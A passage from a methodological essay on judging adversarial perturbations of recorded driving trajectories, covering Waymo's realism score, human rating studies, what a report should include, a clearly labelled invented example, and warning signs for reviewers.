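- interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision
- road: leaving the road, distance to its edge and running a red light

The score is a weighted average. The four motion measures make up 20% of it, according to Cornelisse in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists a single measure, leaving the road, at 25%. None of the measures is jerk, and Waymo now uses smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, which reduce noise but can hide a brief jolt.

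*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers Waymo's score to nuPlan's because Waymo's compares driving with the distribution of human driving, while nuPlan's mostly checks thresholds. But a generator can match that distribution well and still produce impossible paths. Mammen and colleagues computed the motion part of Waymo's score for four generators, and a generative adversarial network scored better than a recurrent model (7.7 against 9.5, where lower is better). Yet the adversarial network's share of valid paths was 86 percentage points below that of the recordings, compared with 65 points for the recurrent model.

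A high score does not guarantee safe driving either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, collided more often than models that scored 0.725. Wang, Xiang and colleagues show a scene in which a recorded car slows down, probably for an obstacle outside the recording car's view. A simulator that copied the braking and stopped in the middle of an empty road scored 0.61, while one that sensibly kept driving scored 0.51.

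Researchers studying attacks can't use the score directly, because an attack produces one altered path per scene instead of 32 possible futures. They could reverse the calculation by generating normal futures with a good simulator and measuring how probable the altered path is among them, but they would need many more than 32 to tell rare driving from impossible driving. A value that drivers choose 1% of the time would be absent from all 32 futures in 72% of cases.

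### Human judgement

The five drivers who rated AdvDO's 50 paths objected to 2.2 of them (4.4%) on average, with a spread of ±1.3. But 50 paths are a small sample. If two of 50 randomly chosen paths break a rule, the true share of rule-breaking paths could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. More raters would not narrow this range much, because they would judge the same 50 paths.

The drivers saw only altered paths, so there is no baseline. They might have objected to 4% of recorded paths too, or to none.

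A better study would show each rater a recorded and an altered drive as animations at normal speed, in random order, and ask which one is altered. If people can't tell, they will be right about half the time, and with 200 independent pairs their score would usually fall between about 43% and 57%. People are likely to notice odd manoeuvres more easily than small jolts, so their judgement supplements the numerical checks.

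### What to report

Readers can only judge a budget if they know its values. Zhang and colleagues published all their upper limits, which is how anyone can see that 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape is suspicious. "The highest acceleration in the dataset", by contrast, could mean 4 or 100 m/s². A report should contain:

- **Data:** the number of drives and of drivers or locations, which drives set the limits, which ones the attack altered, and how many the team excluded and why.
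- **Processing:** the time step, the length of the observed and predicted parts, the smoothing method and its settings, and the kinematic model.
- **Limits:** each value with its unit and source. For a percentile, add the number of values behind it and how much it varies when the team resamples the data.
- **Widening:** the share of drives in which a recorded value widened a limit, and whether it did so for one step or the whole drive.
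- **Use of the budget:** how the attack enforces each limit and how often it reached it.
- **Checks:** every result for recorded and altered drives side by side.
- **Errors:** the error in metres without an attack, with a change of zero passed through the whole procedure, and under several budgets.

Schumann and colleagues themselves recommended studying how the position limit and the control limits affect the results.

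### An invented example

Nobody has run the following test. The dataset and all the numbers are invented to show what a complete report could look like.

The team starts with 6,120 drone-recorded drives at 24 junctions, sampled at 10 Hz. It excludes 70 for tracking jumps and 50 for accelerations above 10 m/s². It sets the limits from 5,000 drives at 20 junctions, and the attack alters 1,000 drives at the other four. Each drive has 12 observed and 12 future positions, so the 5,000 drives give 110,000 informative acceleration values. A Savitzky-Golay filter fits a quadratic curve to nine points at a time.

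| Limit | Value | Source | Drives with a widened limit | Altered steps at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | −3.9 m/s² | 0.5th percentile, 550 values beyond it, −4.2 to −3.6 m/s² on resampling | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Speeding up | 2.6 m/s² | 99.5th percentile, 550 values beyond it, 2.4 to 2.9 m/s² on resampling | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Lateral acceleration | ±3.4 m/s² | 99th percentile of the size, 1,100 values beyond it, 3.1 to 3.6 m/s² on resampling | 4.0% | 3.8% |
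| Acceleration, relative to the recording | ±2 m/s² | Judgement | Not applicable | 11% |
| Rate at which the added acceleration changes | ±4 m/s³ | Judgement | Not applicable | 34% |
| Distance from the recorded position, past and future | 0.5 m | Just over half the free space beside a 1.8 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane | Not applicable | 9% |

Widened limits apply to the whole drive. The attack enforces the absolute limits by clipping, and uses an optimiser to enforce the two limits on the added acceleration. It halves its step whenever a position would leave the 0.5 m range.

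| Check | Recorded drives | Altered drives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size of acceleration | 0.62 m/s² | 0.94 m/s² |
| 99th percentile of jerk | 5.8 m/s³ | 8.1 m/s³ |
| Sign changes of acceleration per drive | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Drives flagged by a newly trained classifier | 10% | 31% |

| Budget | ADE |
|---|---|
| Recorded drives | 0.30 m |
| Change of zero, whole procedure | 0.31 m |
| Position limit 0.25 m | 0.41 m |
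| Position limit 0.5 m | 0.57 m |
| Position limit 0.5 m, relative acceleration limit 1 m/s² | 0.50 m |
| Position limit 0.85 m | 0.92 m |

The procedure itself adds almost no error, and the position limit matters more than the relative limit over the ranges tested. The altered cars switch between braking and speeding up nearly twice as often as the recorded ones. Their paths are drivable but not quite normal, so the team should cap the total change in acceleration and run the attack again.

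### Warning signs for a reviewer

- The budget consists only of a distance in metres, or the study omits the time step.
- Limits come from the dataset's extremes or standard deviations, and nobody has counted the impossible values.
- The study reports no violations, but checked only the limits that the attack enforces.
- Realism figures have no counterpart for unaltered drives.
- Averages are the only evidence that the paths are drivable.
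- The error hardly changes between a very small budget and a large one, which suggests that the processing causes it.
- The attack rarely reaches any limit, yet the study calls the model robust.
- The conclusion depends on a single budget.
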